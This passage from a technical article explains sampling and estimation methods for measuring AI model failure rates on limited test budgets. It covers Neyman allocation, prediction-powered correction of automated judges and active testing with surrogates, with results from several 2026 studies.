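The evaluator can instead sort inputs into groups, called strata, and decide how many random tests to run in each. If group h has a share W_h of usage and the observed failure rate in it is ȳ_h, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat S = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat S] = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

where n_h is the number of tests in the group and σ_h² is the variance of a single result there, or 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the ordinary messages. Moving a test from one group to another lowers the total until W_hσ_h/n_h is the same in every group. The best number of tests is therefore proportional to W_hσ_h, a rule known as Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In the example, W_hσ_h is 0.9 × 0.099 = 0.090 for ordinary messages and 0.1 × 0.490 = 0.049 for drug combinations, so they get 129 and 71 tests.

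| Plan for 200 tests | Ordinary messages | Drug combinations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 180 on average | 20 on average | 1.53 points |
| Proportional to usage | 180 | 20 | 1.28 points |
| Neyman allocation | 129 | 71 | 0.98 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 1.02 points |
| Mostly where failures are | 20 | 180 | 2.04 points |

Random sampling would need about 486 tests to match Neyman allocation. The equal split does almost as well, so a rough guess at the variances is often good enough. But a plan that puts most tests where failures are expected does worse than random sampling, because it includes very few tests of the messages that make up 90% of usage.

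If the evaluator fixes the groups and the number of tests in each beforehand, with at least one test per group, the estimate is unbiased however poor the grouping is. A surrogate that sorts inputs badly just provides less benefit.

### When the variances are unknown

The evaluator doesn't know the variances in advance, since knowing them would mean already knowing the failure rates. The obvious plan is to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot of 20 tests in each group, then divide the remaining 160 tests based on those estimates.

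This can go badly wrong because there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 ordinary messages fails. If none does, the estimated standard deviation in that group is zero, and all 160 remaining tests go to drug combinations. The final estimate will then be about 4.0%, with a reported standard error of less than 0.4 points, so the usual 95% interval will probably miss the true rate of 4.9%.

The estimate is also biased low, by about 0.6 points on average. If the pilot finds no failures among ordinary messages, testing of that group stops and its estimated failure rate stays at zero. If the pilot finds one, many more tests follow and dilute that failure's effect on the estimate.

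The evaluator can remove this bias by calculating a stratified estimate from each phase and averaging the two with weights chosen beforehand, such as 20% for the pilot and 80% for the second phase. As long as every group gets some tests in the second phase, both estimates are unbiased, so their average is too. If the split chosen from the pilot happens to be right, the standard error is still about 1.0 points.

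The evaluator can prevent the zero from starving a group by adding a fixed amount to every estimated standard deviation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, derive such an amount for a related problem, in which several automated judges with different prices and unknown reliability score a list of responses. For K responses, J judges, N₀ pilot scores per combination, scores between 0 and R, and confidence 1 − δ, they add

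$$\tau = R\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_0-1}\,\log\frac{4KJ}{\delta}}$$

With 20 pilot tests in each of the chatbot's two groups and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.73. After a clean pilot, ordinary messages would get about 169 of 200 tests, and the standard error would be about 1.12 points if every test came after the pilot. This split loses some of the benefit of Neyman allocation but still does better than allocating tests in proportion to usage.

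### Correcting a cheap judge

Lee and colleagues assume that every judge is right on average, which they say may be approximately true after calibration. If a judge has systematic errors, an evaluator can measure them with a few human ratings.

Suppose a developer has a very large set of stored replies, an automated judge has graded all of them, and humans have rated a random 200. By the human standard, 5% of the replies are failures. The judge flags 80% of these and 2% of the good replies, so it flags 5.9% in total. Prediction-powered estimation starts from the judge's average over all replies and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the 200:

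$$\hat S = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat y_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\hat y_i)$$

The estimate that uses the judge has a standard error of 1.20 points, compared with 1.54 for the human ratings alone. But if the judge flagged 10% of good replies, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the developer would be better off ignoring the judge.

Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a factor λ fixes this. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For the better judge it is 0.67, which gives a standard error of 1.07 points. For the worse judge it is 0.28, which gives 1.38 points, so even that judge now helps somewhat.

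For a judge that only passes or flags replies, using this λ is the same as calibrating the judge. Humans would confirm 68% of the better judge's flags and find failures in 1% of the replies it passed. Calibration therefore treats a flag as a 68% chance of failure and a pass as a 1% chance, and the difference, 0.67, is λ. In practice, the developer has to estimate these rates from 200 ratings that include only about ten failures, so λ will be uncertain.

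This method saves human ratings but not model runs, because the judge needs replies to grade. To save runs, the evaluator has to use predictions made without running the model, such as those from a surrogate.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the correction with LURE. It replaces each result y with y − λ(ŷ − the average of ŷ over the whole list) and applies the LURE weights. It also changes the sampling, choosing inputs in proportion to the expected size of the corrected result, so an input that will almost certainly fail gets few tests if the prediction ŷ already accounts for the failure.

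They tested this on four tables of numerical data and two sets of images, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The method nearly always had a lower median error than random sampling, plain LURE and an estimate based on the surrogate alone. On the images, random sampling did better than plain LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly and the weights magnified its mistakes. None of these experiments used language models.

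### Results on language models

Berrada and colleagues used LURE with a surrogate that needed much less compute than those in earlier work. The surrogate was a language model that was given a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated afterwards. Their main experiment covered four text-classification datasets and four targets, which were the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, each with and without examples in the prompt. Over budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32%, which is equivalent to having about one and a half times as many random labels. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the 70-billion-parameter target.

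The experiments estimated log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, rather than a failure rate. This made the method sensitive to bad labels. On a set of film reviews, the large surrogate worked poorly for evaluating the large target. Of the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest losses, 75% had the wrong label. Two strong models tend to agree on such a review, so the method rarely selects it and gives it a large weight when it does. A human rater's mistake on an apparently safe prompt could distort a safety evaluation in the same way.

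Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this approach didn't carry over to questions that a model answers by writing out its reasoning. On four benchmarks, two versions of LURE failed to beat random sampling. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target.

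Their alternative uses groups. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and they measure how much its answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and they divide the others into four groups of equal size. If N_h is the number of questions in a group and a_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the number of labels is

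$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)}+0.75\right)$$

The 0.75 ensures that a group doesn't get too few labels when the small model is very consistent on it. The allocation uses none of the target's results, so the estimate stays unbiased.

The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels (23% on average) than random sampling to reach the same error. For one pair of models, the table separates the effects of grouping and allocation. It gives the mean squared error relative to random sampling, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

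| Allocation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Proportional to group size | 91.4% |
| Equal numbers | 90.9% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The figures are noisy despite 3,000 repetitions. At 100 labels, the approximate rule appeared to beat the true one by five points, which must be mostly chance. Replacing 0.75 with 5 makes the allocation almost proportional, yet that version scored 87.6%, so the benefit of unequal allocation may be smaller than the table suggests. Even perfect knowledge of the standard deviations reduced the error by only 17% with these groups.

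The expected reduction in the chatbot example was much larger, at 59%, because the two groups' standard deviations differed by a factor of five. If failure rates range from 20% to 50%, the standard deviations range only from 0.4 to 0.5, so reallocating tests helps little. Safety evaluations in which most inputs almost never cause failures could benefit more than these benchmarks, provided the evaluator can tell in advance which inputs are risky.

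Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, had far more information to do this with. They took 4,400 models from a public leaderboard and used the older half as history for evaluating the newer half. Their surrogate gives each model and each question a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and converts the sum to a probability of a correct answer with a logistic curve. If ĝ is the corresponding probability of failure, their estimate can be written as

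$$\hat S = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\left[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat g_{t-1}(x_j) + \frac{y_t-\hat g_{t-1}(x_t)}{N\,q_t(x_t)}\right]$$

This is the prediction-powered correction with importance weights. The surrogate learns from every result, but the estimate stays unbiased because the predictions and sampling probabilities at draw t depend only on results from earlier draws.

With complete history, the method was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Coverage was steady across newer and older models. On a new benchmark with no history of its own, the method used information from another benchmark and the text of the questions, and was as precise as random sampling with at most 1.32 times as many questions. With no side information, it is not expected to improve on random sampling.

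The guarantee on the intervals holds only as the number of tests grows large. A simple bound that is valid for any number of tests gave an interval of plus or minus 1.57 with 1,200 tests, which is too wide to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. An evaluator with 200 tests therefore relies on experimental evidence that the approximate intervals usually work, and the smallest budgets in those experiments were about 240 and 300 questions.

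### Where active sampling lost

Adaptive methods have also sometimes done worse than simpler ones. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adaptive method that never repeats a question and compares it with random sampling on eight datasets. The method was more precise than random sampling at all ten budgets on the two collections of language-model benchmarks, but less precise at every budget on two other datasets, one about molecules that inhibit HIV and one about online scams.

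It also did worse on three datasets than plain prediction-powered estimation, which uses the same predictions but picks its tests at random. Updating the surrogate after each result seems to have caused this. On those datasets the first update tended to make the predictions worse, and when the researchers kept the surrogate fixed, the adaptive method did better than the random one on all three.

The eighth dataset, of credit-card transactions, is the most worrying for measuring rare failures. Only 223 of its 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. With about 3,560 tests, the adaptive methods' 95% intervals contained the true rate 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% under random sampling. The surrogate had assigned 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that runs that happened to miss these frauds underestimated both the rate and its uncertainty.

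When the goal is to compare versions of a model, an evaluator can also need fewer judge scores without active sampling. If two versions give exactly the same reply, its score cancels out of the difference between them. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, generated replies in a way that made such matches common. After removing duplicates, they avoided 56% of the remaining scores for one small model and 90% for another, without changing the result. This doesn't help estimate S for a single model, because there is no second version for scores to cancel against.

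### When a biased estimate is closer

An unbiased design-based estimate can still be further from the truth than a surrogate's. If S is 5%, an estimate from ten random tests has a standard error of 6.9 points. A surrogate that is off by 3 points would be the better choice until the evaluator could run about 50 random tests.

The experiments fit this pattern. ProEval, which relies entirely on its surrogate, did better with 7 to 20 tests than random sampling or baselines that used LURE-style reweighting. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that the surrogate-only estimate sometimes had the lowest error at very small budgets. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, however, the surrogate-only estimate was usually much worse than LURE, because the surrogate was never updated with the test results and its errors passed directly into the estimate. For rare failures in simulators, importance sampling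 with only a few dozen final tests also gave more variable estimates than the surrogate alone.

Adding a design-based correction to a Gaussian process removes the bias but reintroduces much of the noise. With 13 random tests and S at 5%, the correction alone could have a standard error of about 6 points if the predictions explain little of the variation between runs. That would cancel most of the benefit of a good prior, so an evaluator with so few tests has to decide whether to trust the prior. With 200 tests, the correction adds little enough noise to be acceptable.

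### Keeping some random tests aside

Random tests of the model can reveal a large error in the surrogate's estimate. The evaluator should record the surrogate's predictions before running these tests and should not fit the surrogate to the results until the check is finished. A flexible surrogate can fit almost any result included in its data.

Smaller errors are hard to detect. Suppose the surrogate estimates S at 2% and the true rate is 5%. With 50 held-out tests, the evaluator might reject the surrogate if at least four fail. That would happen about 2% of the time if the surrogate were right, and only 24% of the time at the true rate. Detecting the error 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes roughly 190 tests. By then the evaluator has used almost the whole budget on random sampling and hardly needs the surrogate.

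Holding back 50 of 200 tests also makes the main estimate less precise. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, it rises by about 15%, which would take Neyman allocation's standard error in the chatbot example from 0.98 to 1.13 points. With a stationary surrogate, the loss of precision may be larger or smaller, depending on how similar the inputs are.

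An evaluator who uses importance weighting can run the check with almost no extra testing. With τ = 0.5, the evaluator tosses a coin before each test to decide whether to draw the input from the usage distribution or from the surrogate's probabilities. About 100 of the 200 tests then come from the usage distribution and form an ordinary random sample. If the evaluator records a prediction before each of these tests, they can be used for both the check and the weighted estimate.

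A random pilot can also help decide whether adaptive testing is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues compared the variance of the plain results with the initial variance of the weighted corrections. The ratio of the two was a good guide to where their method would beat random sampling, but they calculated it afterwards, using every label. They suggest estimating it from a small pilot but have not yet tested this. If S is 1%, a pilot of 50 tests has a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case it would provide no information about the failures the surrogate missed.
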